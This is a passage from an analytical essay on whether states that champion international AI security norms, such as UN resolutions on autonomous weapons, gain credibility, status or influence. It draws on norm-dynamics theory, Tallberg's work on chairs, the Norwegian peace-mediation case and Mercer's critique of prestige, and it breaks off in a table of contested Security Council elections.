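# Does leading on international AI security rules bring a state credibility and influence?

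## What does it mean for a state to shape AI security norms, and what might it gain?

In December 2025 Austria and thirty co-sponsors put a resolution on autonomous weapons to a vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Once activated, such weapons select and attack targets without further human action. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 164 states voted in favour and six against, including the United States and Russia, while China abstained.

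Austria is one of the states trying to lead international talks on the security risks of AI. The talks cover autonomous weapons, AI that supports military decisions, AI in nuclear command, and the loss of human control over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Many of these states are middle powers, which rank below the great powers but still have notable diplomatic, economic or military weight. Scholars disagree about the category's boundaries. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count a jurisdiction as an AI middle power if it hosts no developer of frontier AI but still carries weight through its market, its regional influence or its rule-making. Kenya, Nigeria and the European Union all qualify.

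Governments say they work on AI security norms because of the dangers of AI, but they also want others to notice their work. When 128 states agreed on a text about autonomous weapons in Geneva in September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced it online as an important step that the Netherlands, as chair, had helped to shape, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It is much harder to establish whether other governments noticed and whether they now treat the Netherlands any differently.

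### Norms, and what a state might gain by leading on them

A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) stresses the "ought" because people praise those who keep to a norm and disapprove of those who break it. A state that breaks a norm usually feels it has to explain itself, so researchers can look for such explanations as evidence that a norm exists. The paper's example is the United States, which kept explaining why it needed landmines in Korea and would not have had to if there were no norm against them.

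AI security norms are expectations about limiting the dangers AI poses to peace and security, in weapons, military decisions and the most capable general systems. It can be hard to tell from a state's explanation of its vote whether it accepts these norms. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI that it had supported in an earlier version. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation warned of a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. This objection to international governance leaves open whether the United States shares the expectation that armed forces should use AI responsibly.

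A norm entrepreneur is a state, group or person that tries to persuade others to accept a new norm. The classic case is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker whose campaign after the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. A state in this role drafts texts, collects co-sponsors, hosts conferences and chairs meetings. It shapes the norm if this work changes what others come to expect.

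A state's influence on norms can sometimes be traced to a single phrase. The Dutch chair of the Geneva talks added "context-appropriate human control and judgment" to the draft under discussion to bridge a long disagreement over how much control the law requires. Bruun and colleagues found that most states had endorsed the term by the end of 2025, though India and Israel had reservations. However, a chair works on behalf of the whole meeting, so it is not obvious how much of this influence to attribute to the Netherlands.

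As for what the leading state might gain, four words tend to run together.

- **Credibility** is the degree to which other states believe that a state means what it says and will act on it.
- **Status** is a state's rank or standing in the eyes of a group of other states.
- **Influence** is the ability to change what other states decide or do.
- **Soft power**, a term of the political scientist Joseph Nye, is the ability to get what one wants by attraction, without payment or force.

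Credibility, status, soft power and influence are different things a state might gain by promoting a security norm. Suppose a small country forbids its own army to use autonomous weapons and proposes that all other countries do the same. Other governments may believe the country is sincere but keep buying the weapons, which would give it credibility without influence. They may ask its ambassador to chair the next round of talks, which is a mark of status, without changing their defence plans. If a neighbour copies the ban because it admires the country, that is soft power. If a great power then blocks the proposal with one objection, it has had the most influence on the outcome without winning anyone's admiration.

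MacDonald and Parent argue in *The Status of Status in World Politics* that the usual scholarly definition of status hides a conflict between standing, or how high a state ranks, and membership, or whether it belongs to the group. A state that leads on AI might want either one, and they require different evidence. Following norms may raise a state's status. Miller, Cramer and colleagues contend that policymakers judge other states by how well they conform to shared expectations, as well as by their wealth and arms, and reward them accordingly. If so, a country with a modest army could gain status this way. But their claim is about states that follow norms, and it does not show that states gain anything extra by creating them.

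A state may also gain status for a while from credibility it has not earned. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, describe "norm signalling", in which a state makes a show of supporting a norm to gain reputation or a place in certain discussions, but does not change its behaviour.

### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages, and a leading state has different work to do in each.

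During emergence, norm entrepreneurs persuade others by naming and framing a problem, usually in competition with an older idea of what is proper. Dunant, for example, had to convince commanders that captured doctors and their supplies were not spoils of war. Entrepreneurs also need a platform, such as a campaign group or a UN committee, and in most cases they need to get the norm built into specific rules or organisations so that states know what counts as a violation. Most AI security norms are still at this stage, in which a government drafts and sponsors proposals and lobbies other governments one by one.

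If enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty states had granted women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention demanded it in the United States, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on landmines in May 1997, and roughly twice as many signed the treaty that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm. A "critical" state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. Some states also count because of their moral stature, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without the support of every critical state,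 as the landmine norm did without the United States.

In the next stage, the cascade, states adopt the norm without much pressure from their own citizens, because other states praise those that conform and censure those that do not, sometimes adding material rewards and sanctions. Early adopters do much of the praising and censuring. Governments respond because they want legitimacy and a sense of belonging, and because their leaders want others to think well of them.

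In the last stage, internalisation, states follow the norm out of habit, professionals such as military lawyers absorb it in training, and people stop debating it. A leading state can help by teaching the rule to other armed forces, as the Red Cross did with the Geneva Convention. The state may get little credit for this, because people pay little attention to the origin of something they take for granted.

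The account has limits that matter for AI. By its own description, its ideas about the tipping point are tentative, and scholars cannot yet explain why norms tip or predict when. Many norms never reach that point. The 164 votes for Austria's text, from more than four-fifths of the UN's 193 members, do not show that a norm on AI weapons has tipped. A state gives up nothing by voting for the text, so its vote is a much weaker commitment than adopting a rule for its own army, and the critical states are those most likely to build the weapons. Sweijs and Romansky, who apply the three stages to military AI, add that a norm spreads more easily when outsiders can check compliance, which secrecy about military systems makes difficult.

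The theory also doesn't cover what the leader gains. Finnemore and Sikkink say the entrepreneurs of the first stage act mostly out of empathy, altruism and belief in the cause. They introduce esteem in the second stage, as a motive for followers. They do expect states that feel insecure about their status to take up new norms most eagerly, which would explain why a government hopes to gain standing but doesn't show that it will.

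### Where states negotiate, and who can stop them

A leading state has to choose a forum, and the forum's decision rule settles much of what it can achieve there.

The oldest venue for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties discuss them in Geneva. It works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This appeals to a state that wants to lead because anything agreed has the assent of the United States, Russia and China, which all take part. But one objector can block anything, including the timetable. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and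 Israel opposed the approach and the proposal failed. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure, rather than weapons, forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings that week. The parties did agree on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, but they left its legal nature open.

The First Committee in New York, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security, decides by majority vote and sends its texts to the full Assembly. A state leading an effort there can therefore get a text through even if a great power objects. A month before the Geneva conference, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Much the same request had a different result in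 Geneva, where a different decision rule applied.

An outvoted state can still object, or refuse to take part in what follows. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records Russia's complaint in 2023 that the first Austrian resolution sought to undermine the CCW's work. Russia could not prevent the vote. The United States was also unable to prevent a vote in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved a scientific panel on civilian AI by 117 votes to 2. The American delegate said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and the panel went ahead with two Americans on it, AP (2026) reports.

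Winning by majority can mean rather little, though. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, passed a Russian resolution on civilian AI with 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions, so more of the participating states declined to support the text than supported it. The figures come from *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

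Summits rely on voluntary endorsement. Examples include the REAIM summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands began with South Korea in 2023, and the AI safety summits, which Britain opened at Bletchley Park the same year. The host chooses the guests, drafts the text and can move fast. A state that objects can refuse to endorse the text but cannot block it. However, a host may settle for vague wording to win more endorsements. Sweijs and Romansky note that critics faulted the first REAIM document, and a similar declaration led by the United States, for never defining "responsible AI". They also count at least seven international initiatives on military AI alone, and some governments worry that such efforts outside the UN will fragment the field.

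The G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, issues joint statements only when all its members agree. The member that holds the yearly presidency has a real advantage because it sets the agenda and prepares the drafts, but any other member can insist on removing a sentence. If the members cannot agree on a statement, the presidency can publish a summary in its own name, which does not commit the other members.

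When objectors block a forum, willing states can negotiate a stand-alone treaty outside it, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The resulting treaty does not bind states that stay out. At the end of 2025, most governments still regarded the CCW as the best forum for addressing autonomous weapons, according to Bruun and colleagues.

### What a text commits states to

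A forum's decision rule determines who can block a text, but not whether the text is legally binding. A consensus forum can produce a non-binding text, and a handful of states can conclude a binding treaty among themselves.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. A General Assembly resolution records the majority's view and, on matters such as these, only recommends action, even when its wording is strong. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that in December 2025 the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against the resolution, and it placed no new legal duty on them. Security Council resolutions can bind states, but those four and China can each veto them. Austria's milder resolution, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous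 weapons systems*, called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

A political declaration is a text that states endorse publicly but that does not legally bind them. Unlike a resolution, it has a list of supporters and no recorded votes against, so a reluctant government can simply leave its name off. Non-binding texts can still matter, since a norm may start in one and later become law. Most AI norms have not become law, even domestically. Schwab and colleagues mapped the provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions and found only 22 percent of them in binding law.

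### Two questions to keep apart

An initiative can succeed to different degrees. At the least, states adopt a text. A binding text is a greater success, and a change in what their armed forces or companies do is greater still. The state that led the initiative gains if it ends up with more credibility, status or influence than it would otherwise have had. Whether the initiative succeeds and whether the state gains are separate questions, so four combinations are possible.

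| | The leader gained | The leader did not gain |
|---|---|---|
| **The initiative succeeded** | States accept the norm, and they trust, respect or heed its sponsor more than before. | States accept the norm, but they credit someone else, forget who began it, or resent the sponsor. |
| **The initiative failed** | The proposal stalls, but the sponsor comes away with a better reputation or more say in later talks. | The proposal stalls, and the sponsor has spent money and goodwill for nothing. |

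People often use the same evidence, usually a vote count, to answer both questions. A vote count only measures support for a text on a given day. The United States voted for Austria's resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, a shift that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration in Washington and to rising geopolitical tension. That shift is weak evidence that Austria's standing rose in the first year and fell in the second. Claims that belong in the lower left box need particular scrutiny, because a government whose proposal has failed has a strong incentive to say that it gained respect by trying.

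## How could leading on a norm turn into influence?

Diplomats and scholars offer four main explanations of how leading on a norm could bring a state influence. The state may control the procedure of the talks, earn moral authority, become the state that others consult, or build up favours and trust that it can use in other negotiations. These explanations depend on different conditions and would leave different evidence. Some also depend on what other governments think of the leader, and the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argues that governments are very bad at judging what others think of them.

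### Control of procedure

The chair of a negotiation has real powers. Under the rules in the United Nations' *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, a committee can conduct formal activity only when its chair or vice-chair is presiding.

Jonas Tallberg (2006) argues in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* that governments, though protective of their authority, give such powers to one state because talks among many states tend to break down without a chair. The agenda becomes overcrowded or keeps shifting. Delegations hide how much they would concede, so they can miss a deal that all of them would have accepted. A group of states also cannot bargain with outsiders unless someone speaks for it. States therefore let the chair manage the agenda, broker compromises and represent the group.

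Brokering gives the chair the most means of influence. Delegations tell the chair in private what terms they could accept, so the chair knows more about this than anyone else. The chair also writes the single text that replaces the competing proposals, and decides what the meeting discusses, in what order and for how long. These advantages help the group reach an agreement at all. But often several agreements would leave every state better off, and Tallberg expects the chair to steer the group towards the one the chair prefers.

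Suppose every delegation would reluctantly accept a rule that a human must approve each target, and would also accept a looser rule that a human must approve each mission. None has said so in public, and only the chair has heard in private what each would accept. If the chair's government prefers the looser rule, the chair can write it into the draft. The other delegations will probably accept it, because they do not know that everyone would have accepted the stricter one.

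The chair's freedom to choose a text depends on the decision rule. If every state must agree, the chair has few options because few texts will satisfy everyone. Majority voting gives it more. Its freedom also depends on how it got the job. Where the post rotates, states give each other some latitude because each will get its turn. Where they elect a chair, they can pick a country with moderate or weak views on the subject, limit its term, or appoint a co-chair to monitor it.

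Tallberg tested this on the European Union, where the presidency of the Council of Ministers rotated among member states every six months. In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, he used documents and interviews to reconstruct six negotiations from 1999 to 2002, and asked whether each would have ended the same way with a different government in the chair. He chose cases in which the presiding government's view was at one end of the range, because its influence would be easier to see and its preferred outcome harder to reach. In all six, the presiding government helped members agree and also moved the outcome toward its own preference, although scholars had earlier seen the presidency as a responsibility without power. Small countries did this as well as large ones. In 1999, for example, Finland used its turn to advance its Northern Dimension initiative, and Germany used its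 turn to delay a directive on recycling cars.

The evidence is good, but it shows that a chair can tilt an outcome, not how often chairs do so, because Tallberg left out cases in which the chair had no strong view. Comparing the actual chair with an imagined alternative also takes judgement, however careful the reconstruction. The European Union is an unusual organisation too, although Tallberg reviewed talks on European security, world trade, the law of the sea, the ozone layer and climate change and concluded that the power of the chair is a general phenomenon.

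A chair has less influence in Geneva than in Brussels, because the CCW's parties both decide by consensus and appoint the chair themselves. The Dutch chair's compromise wording on human control is consistent with this, since a chair with no preference might have written much the same thing.

A state can also draft the text without chairing the negotiations. Austria drafted its General Assembly resolutions as a sponsor, so it did not have to be neutral and needed only a majority. The host of a summit has similar freedom. In *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (2002), Tallberg describes research on negotiators whose proposals become "focal points", solutions that participants converge on because they are uncertain or face too many competing options. A state's early draft can become a focal point in this way if it is decent.

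If controlling procedure were producing influence, the adopted text would contain wording from the leader's draft that another likely chair would not have written. Subjects awkward for the leader would be moved later in the timetable or dropped. The effect should also weaken once someone else takes the chair. The mechanism's main limitation is that it gives a state influence over one text for a limited period, and the state may have no more say in the next negotiation than it had before.

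A chair can open and close meetings without anyone's goodwill, but it can broker a deal only if delegations reveal what they want. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) compares the climate talks that failed at Copenhagen in 2009 with those that produced the Paris Agreement in 2015. It finds that negotiators let a chair mediate only when they think the chair is competent and is acting in good faith and in everyone's interest. Tallberg sets out a rival theory along these lines, in which a chair's authority comes from legitimacy, which it can easily lose by breaking the norm of impartiality. A chair may therefore have the most influence over a text when other delegations don't notice that influence, which is a problem for a government that also wants credit.

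### Moral authority

The second explanation is that other states respect a country for doing good, and that this respect raises its status. *Moral authority and status in International Relations* (Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of how small and middle powers might gain status this way. Status depends on what a whole group of states believes, so a country cannot get it by declaring that it has it, or by winning the admiration of only one other state.

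Social identity theory, which psychologists developed to explain how groups seek esteem, describes three strategies that can be applied to states. A state can imitate higher-status states, as when a small country takes on extra responsibility for international order. It can compete on a measure its peers already care about, such as the amount of aid it gives. Or it can be creative and try to get others to value something it is already good at, for instance by ranking donors on aid as a share of national income. A state that cannot build frontier AI and asks the world to admire restraint in using it is following the third strategy.

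In rough outline, the state would first do something visibly good for international peace and security, more than others expect from a country of its size. A great power would then acknowledge this in public. Because everyone watches great powers, the acknowledgement would change what other governments believe about the smaller state. That state would then get into meetings it would otherwise have missed, where it could make its case.

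For this to work, the state needs a record that makes its goodness believable. Wohlforth and colleagues remark that Montenegro would find this harder than a country with a century of such efforts behind it. A great power also has to find the good deed useful, or at least harmless. That is a problem on autonomous weapons, because Austria is unlikely to get public thanks from the United States and Russia for a resolution they both voted against. A state may instead challenge the great powers and gain standing among its peers that it values more than the standing it loses with the great powers. Wohlforth and colleagues suggest that Sweden's active neutrality in the Cold War might be an example.

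States compare themselves with countries that resemble them, and status among small states is mostly relative. The competition that matters to Norway is with Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Finland and Denmark, though it may also compete with Fiji and Nepal to supply troops for UN peacekeeping and with Qatar over humanitarian relief. If Norway and its peers all host AI conferences, none of them gains status over the others by doing so.

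The same problem affects great-power praise. Wohlforth and colleagues cite President Obama's remark that Norway "punches above its weight" as recognition of Norway's standing. They also note that Obama said the same of Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines. Praise given to five countries, three of them in the same peer group, does little to raise any one of them above the rest.

#### The Norwegian case

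Norway is the best-documented case of a state seeking status through peace. In the 1890s the Norwegian poet Bjørnstjerne Bjørnson argued that a lack of power conferred a special status. After the Cold War the government made peace mediation a trademark. Its foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, stood on the White House lawn with Bill Clinton, Yasser Arafat and Yitzhak Rabin in 1993 at the end of the Oslo talks. Norwegians later mediated in the Balkans, the Sudans and Sri Lanka, and in 2004 the foreign ministry created a permanent unit for mediation.

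Norwegian ministers have said that their country's peace work brought them attention and access abroad. Jan Petersen, a Conservative who had criticised the policy in opposition, became foreign minister in 2001. His British counterpart, Jack Straw, wanted to talk about Sri Lanka before anything else, as did people in Brussels, and the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, asked about it too. "Peace processes make us interesting," Petersen said the following year. Knut Vollebæk, an earlier foreign minister, recalled that Powell's predecessor, Madeleine Albright, asked him to help in Haiti because Norway had done good work elsewhere. He agreed, though he had no great desire to get involved there, and the access this gave him eventually let him raise salmon and other subjects.

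Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that the policy raised Norway's status at low cost. Both claims deserve some doubt. Mediation itself cost little, but it came with large amounts of aid. Norway's contribution to the Balkans equalled that of the whole European Union, and the service of 21,000 Norwegians with the UN force in Lebanon helped open the way to the Oslo talks. The testimony that Norway gained status comes mostly from Norwegians who ran the policy, and Wohlforth and colleagues concede that peace may have mattered more to Norway's image of itself than to its status abroad.

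The ministers also describe access, which is less than influence. Vollebæk could talk to the Americans about salmon, but he did not say that they changed their policy on it. In the Haiti story, the influence was mainly Albright's, since she got Norway to do something it had not planned to do.

Norway's experience supports separating an initiative's success from its leader's gain. Its peace efforts in the Middle East and Sri Lanka are now widely seen as less successful than they first appeared, yet they gave Norwegian ministers access to foreign governments. However, the ministers had this access while the talks were under way and those governments wanted news of them. It is less clear that a sponsor keeps such access after a process fails.

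Evidence that a leading state has moral authority would have to come from outside that state. If it had that authority, foreign governments would praise it by name rather than as part of a group, offer it roles that its peers also wanted, and sometimes defer to its judgement when they had no other reason to.

### Expertise and networks

When a foreign ministry leads a negotiation, its diplomats also learn the subject, the rules of procedure, and which governments hold firm views and which are waiting to hear from an ally. Tallberg lists this knowledge among the advantages of a chair, and notes that other states could acquire much of the technical and procedural part themselves, but only with effort. It is often easier for them to ask the diplomats who already have it.

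The leader gains influence when other governments consult it before settling their own positions. A ministry asks what a term means or which wording might pass, and the answer shapes the options it considers. Tallberg's earlier paper reports the political scientist Oran Young's distinction between three kinds of leader. Structural leaders turn material resources into bargaining leverage, entrepreneurial leaders rely on negotiating skill, and intellectual leaders use ideas to change how others think about the problem. A middle power has few material resources to use as leverage, but it can attempt the other two kinds of leadership.

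This mechanism may explain some of what Norway's ministers attribute to their country's good reputation. Straw had reason to ask Petersen about Sri Lanka whether or not he admired Norway, because Norway was the mediator and knew things that Britain did not. The anecdote therefore fits both mechanisms, and a less virtuous country with the same information would probably have received most of the same questions.

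Expertise produces lasting influence only if the knowledge is scarce and the state keeps the people who hold it. Norway's permanent unit is a sensible way to keep them. But the secretariats of international organisations hold much of the procedural knowledge, and they will help the next chair just as readily. AI middle powers have particular difficulty gaining technical knowledge of frontier AI because they have no developers of their own to learn from. The knowledge such a state can realistically offer is diplomatic, such as which definition India could accept and why an earlier draft failed. This knowledge has some value after years of talks on autonomous weapons.

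States can also buy networks. Wohlforth and colleagues cite a 2014 *New York Times* report that Norway had funded American non-governmental organisations working on Norwegian priorities, partly to make those priorities more visible in Washington. When a state pays for attention in this way, its leadership on a norm may have contributed little to the attention it gets.

If the leader's influence came from its expertise, other countries' ministries would consult it before deciding their positions, and would keep doing so after its term as chair ended. Other countries would also adopt definitions its officials drafted in their military manuals or laws.

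### Favours and trust in other negotiations

The most ambitious claim is that leading on AI security helps a state in talks on other subjects. Favours and reputation could both carry over. A favour creates a debt between particular governments. For example, a state chairing the talks might find wording that spares a delegation embarrassment, then some months later ask that delegation's government for support in an election to a UN body. A reputation is a belief about what a state is like, and anyone can hold it, including governments that owe the state nothing.

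A favour is repaid only if the person who owes it remembers it, has something the leading state wants, and has the authority to give it. Diplomats who negotiate on weapons in Geneva, for example, usually don't have the authority to decide their country's fishing quotas. A Norwegian diplomat quoted by Wohlforth and colleagues said that raising other issues first got him a hearing when he then brought up Norway's direct interests, but that there was a limit to how much attention he could ask for.

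A reputation earned on one issue may not help a state on another. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. If a state cannot rely on its reputation from one military crisis to the next, it seems optimistic to expect a reputation for fairness in AI talks to help it in a tariff dispute. But Mercer was studying how governments read each other under threat of war, whereas negotiators in Geneva spend years working with the same people on a shared text.

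Walker and Biedenkopf's findings suggest a possible limit on the influence a state gains from chairing negotiations. Negotiators trust a chair they believe is competent and acting for everyone. They could reasonably still believe this when the same diplomat, or perhaps the same country, takes on a similar role. That belief matters much less when the country bargains for itself, because nobody expects it to act for everyone. So a state that chairs well on AI weapons may find it easier to become chair of the next arms control conference, but I would not expect it to get better terms on trade.

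Ill will might also carry over. A government has some reason to be unhelpful on other issues if it thinks a leading state has bypassed it, as Russia thought Austria did by taking the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly.

Good evidence that goodwill from leading on a norm carries over would be a concession in an unrelated negotiation that the other state would not otherwise have made, preferably with some record of the reason. Such evidence is hard to get, which probably explains why claims about carried-over goodwill so often rest on anecdotes.

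### Mercer's objection

Mercer (2017), in *The Illusion of International Prestige*, argues that most policymakers and scholars are wrong to believe that prestige gives a state authority and is therefore worth making sacrifices for.

To find out whether a policy has raised its prestige, a government would have to study what foreign policymakers think. Mercer finds that governments do not do this, because they feel they already know. They treat their own pride in what their country did as evidence that others admire it, and their shame as evidence that their prestige has fallen.

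The other reason is that foreign policymakers have political and psychological incentives to explain another state's behaviour in ways that give it no prestige. When the Dutch foreign minister publicised his country's part in the Geneva text, a sceptical official elsewhere could have concluded that the chair was only doing its job, that the great powers had decided to allow a text, or that the Dutch wanted good publicity. None of these explanations would improve the official's opinion of the Netherlands.

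Together, the two parts of the argument explain how a government can go on believing it has prestige when it has none. It feels admired and does not check, and other governments have no particular reason to tell it that they do not admire it. Mercer concludes that states "should not chase what they cannot catch".

Mercer's evidence, as Beaumont (2025) summarises it in *Rational Illusions*, comes from the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain defeated two Boer republics in southern Africa. Some members of Britain's political elite thought the victory had raised the country's status by showing that it could project power over a great distance. Others thought Britain had lowered its status by using "uncivilised" tactics. One would expect this disagreement if people were judging the world's opinion by their own feelings about the war, since a careful reading of foreign opinion should have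 brought their views closer together.

Another possibility is that foreign opinion was divided, with some observers impressed by the army and others appalled by its methods, and that each British camp may have listened only to the opinions it liked. That would still be poor judgement, but it would mean that Britain could gain some prestige from the war. Mercer also uses the war to support his claim that foreign policymakers discount prestige, but a single war is limited evidence that they do so systematically.

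### Replies to Mercer

Beaumont accepts much of the criticism but argues that seeking status can still serve a purpose, because a government can benefit at home from a ranking that foreigners do not recognise. In the 2000s, for instance, the British government called itself a leader of nuclear disarmament while acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. Few other countries saw Britain that way, but the claim helped to reconcile some of the government's anti-nuclear supporters to the policy. A minister who announces leadership on AI security may likewise be speaking mainly to voters. This explains well why governments keep making such claims, but it does not show that leadership brings influence abroad. If anything, it makes a government's statements about its own standing even weaker evidence of such influence.

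Barnhart, in *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*, argues that states compete for prestige because they want to persuade others to listen to them. Mercer argues that the attempt fails, which is compatible with Barnhart's account of the motive.

A more promising reply is that Mercer studied a great power at war, and a small state at a negotiation is in a different position. Much of the research on these questions also focuses on war; Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), for example, reviewed reputation and status as motives for it. Britain's rivals had an obvious interest in belittling its victory in southern Africa, but Norway doesn't threaten other states by hosting peace talks. Halvdan Koht, who later became Norway's foreign minister, similarly argued in 1902 that others could believe a small state's calls for change because it was visibly not seeking power. Chairing a negotiation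 is also a service to the other delegations, which can judge the quality of the work directly.

This reply works better for some audiences than for others. A great power loses nothing by praising a small country, so it has little reason to discount what the country did. The country's peers do have a reason, because they compete with it for the same recognition. If Wohlforth and colleagues are right that the competition that matters is among peers, the states whose admiration a small state most wants should discount its actions most. A small state's government can also mistake its own pride for prestige. In the early 2000s, Norwegian diplomats described their country as a "humanitarian superpower", until a new foreign minister reportedly asked them in 2005 to use "humanitarian great power" instead.

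One can also answer Mercer by looking at what other states do instead of how they feel. MacDonald and Parent distinguish standing from membership. Standing consists of opinions, which are easy to imagine and hard to check, while membership shows in conduct, such as an invitation or a seat on a drafting group. Petersen may have misjudged how much people admired Norway, but he was unlikely to be mistaken about which subject Straw raised first. Mercer's objection weakens this kind of testimony less than it weakens a minister's sense that the country is respected. However, a minister who is pleased with a policy will tend to remember the meetings where it helped.

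### Which mechanisms survive

A chair's control of procedure depends little on prestige. The chair decides the order of business whether or not other delegations admire its country, and a sponsor's wording can end up in a resolution that half of them privately resent. The part of the chair's job that requires trust is more open to doubt, but trust in a chair is not the same as prestige. Delegations have to decide whether to reveal their bottom lines to the chair, and they will suffer if they misjudge that person. They therefore have a strong practical reason to assess the chair accurately, which they don't have when they are idly ranking other countries.

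Expertise can still bring influence for a similar reason, because an official who needs an answer quickly will call whoever has it. Individual favours can too, since a ministry can owe another a favour whatever anyone thinks of the other in general. A broad reputation that follows a state from one issue to another is much more doubtful, because governments with no direct experience of the state's conduct would have to interpret it generously, and Mercer claims they tend not to.

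Mercer's argument weakens the case for moral authority more than for any other mechanism. Moral authority requires other states to defer to a country because they admire its goodness. Mercer says governments imagine that others hold this kind of belief but do not hold it themselves, and the Norwegian evidence does not refute him. A weaker version is still credible, in which a great power finds a small state's good works useful and rewards it with access. But that reward depends on the great power approving of the project. A state that leads on AI weapons against the wishes of Washington and Moscow would have to seek recognition from its peers, which are also its competitors.

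## How would we know that a state had gained anything?

In October 1998, ten months after governments signed the landmine treaty that Canada had championed, Canada won a two-year seat on the UN Security Council. In *Prime Minister Applauds Canadian Security Council Success* (Prime Minister's Office, 1998), Jean Chrétien called the vote a recognition of Canada's long support for the UN. He also called it another high point in a period of "historic success on the landmine treaty" and the International Criminal Court.

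Chrétien did not say that the treaty had won Canada the seat, though listeners could easily have taken it that way. To find out whether it did, we would need to know how many votes Canada would have received without the treaty. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from other cases, and the obvious comparisons are misleading.

The main difficulty is that states that lead on norms were already different from other states. By 1998 Canada had served five terms on the UN Security Council, had a long record in peacekeeping and had embassies all over the world. A country like that would win Council seats more often than average even without its work on landmines. Comparing leaders with all other states therefore mixes the effect of leading with the effects of being rich, trusted and active.

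Causation can also run the other way. Other governments may let a state lead because they already trust it, or a state may take up a popular cause because it is running for office. Austria declared its candidacy for a Council seat about fifteen years before the June 2026 vote, more than a decade before its first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign may therefore have been one reason for the resolutions, even if the resolutions also helped the campaign.

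### What one could measure

Elections to UN bodies are the most popular measure. Nearly every government votes, the seats are worth having, and the ballot is secret, so a state can vote against a candidate without offending it. However, a vote count does not show why states voted as they did. The General Assembly's criteria for electing members of the Human Rights Council refer to candidates' human rights records, but Universal Rights Group's *Human Rights Council elections* reports that from 2006 to 2015 states based their votes largely on bilateral diplomatic concerns.

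A second measure is whether other states choose a country to chair or host talks. This is closer to the subject, but a country may get the chair by rotation or because its views are weak, and a host may simply be the government that offered to pay. Senior jobs for a country's nationals can also have other explanations. Early in 1998 Louise Fréchette, a Canadian, became the UN's first deputy secretary-general. Malone (2000), in *Eyes on the Prize*, reports that Canada had not sought the post and that Fréchette had strong credentials and had worked closely with the secretary-general, Kofi Annan. Her appointment may therefore not have been another reward for the landmine treaty, although it looks like one. It even made some people at the UN wonder whether Canada was being greedy in running for the Council as well.

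One could also count the co-sponsors a state attracts for texts on unrelated subjects. If Austria's work on autonomous weapons had made it more persuasive in general, its resolutions on minority rights, for example, might draw more co-sponsors than before. Few other measures test whether goodwill carries over to other subjects. But co-sponsoring requires almost nothing of a government, and the number depends heavily on the wording of the text and on how hard the sponsor's diplomats work that month.

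Opinion surveys can measure foreign views directly, and researchers can repeat them. But they usually cover the public, and most people have never heard of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Diplomats know who led the talks, but those from the leading state have an interest in concluding that it gained something, and Mercer's argument about imagined prestige applies fully to them. Interviews with other countries' diplomats would be better evidence, if the interviewer does not mention the initiative first.

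These measures also reflect different kinds of gain. A Council seat is mostly a sign of status, while co-sponsors for an unrelated text would be evidence of influence. Neither shows that other governments believe what a state says about its own army's use of AI.

### Contested elections in the Western group

People often cite Security Council elections as evidence that a state has gained influence. The General Assembly fills five of the ten temporary seats each year, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes, which came to 118 in 1998 and about 128 in 2020 and 2026. The seats belong to regional groups, and most groups usually agree on their candidates in advance. The Western European and Others Group, which includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, often does not. Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026) counts seven contested races among the group's last eleven.

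The table lists seven contests since 1992, including three of the seven already mentioned. The selection favours elections that people have used to argue about reputation.

| Year | Winners (votes) | Loser (votes) | Record on peace or weapons norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Spain (118), New Zealand (117, third ballot) | Sweden (55, third ballot) | Sweden had an excellent general reputation. |
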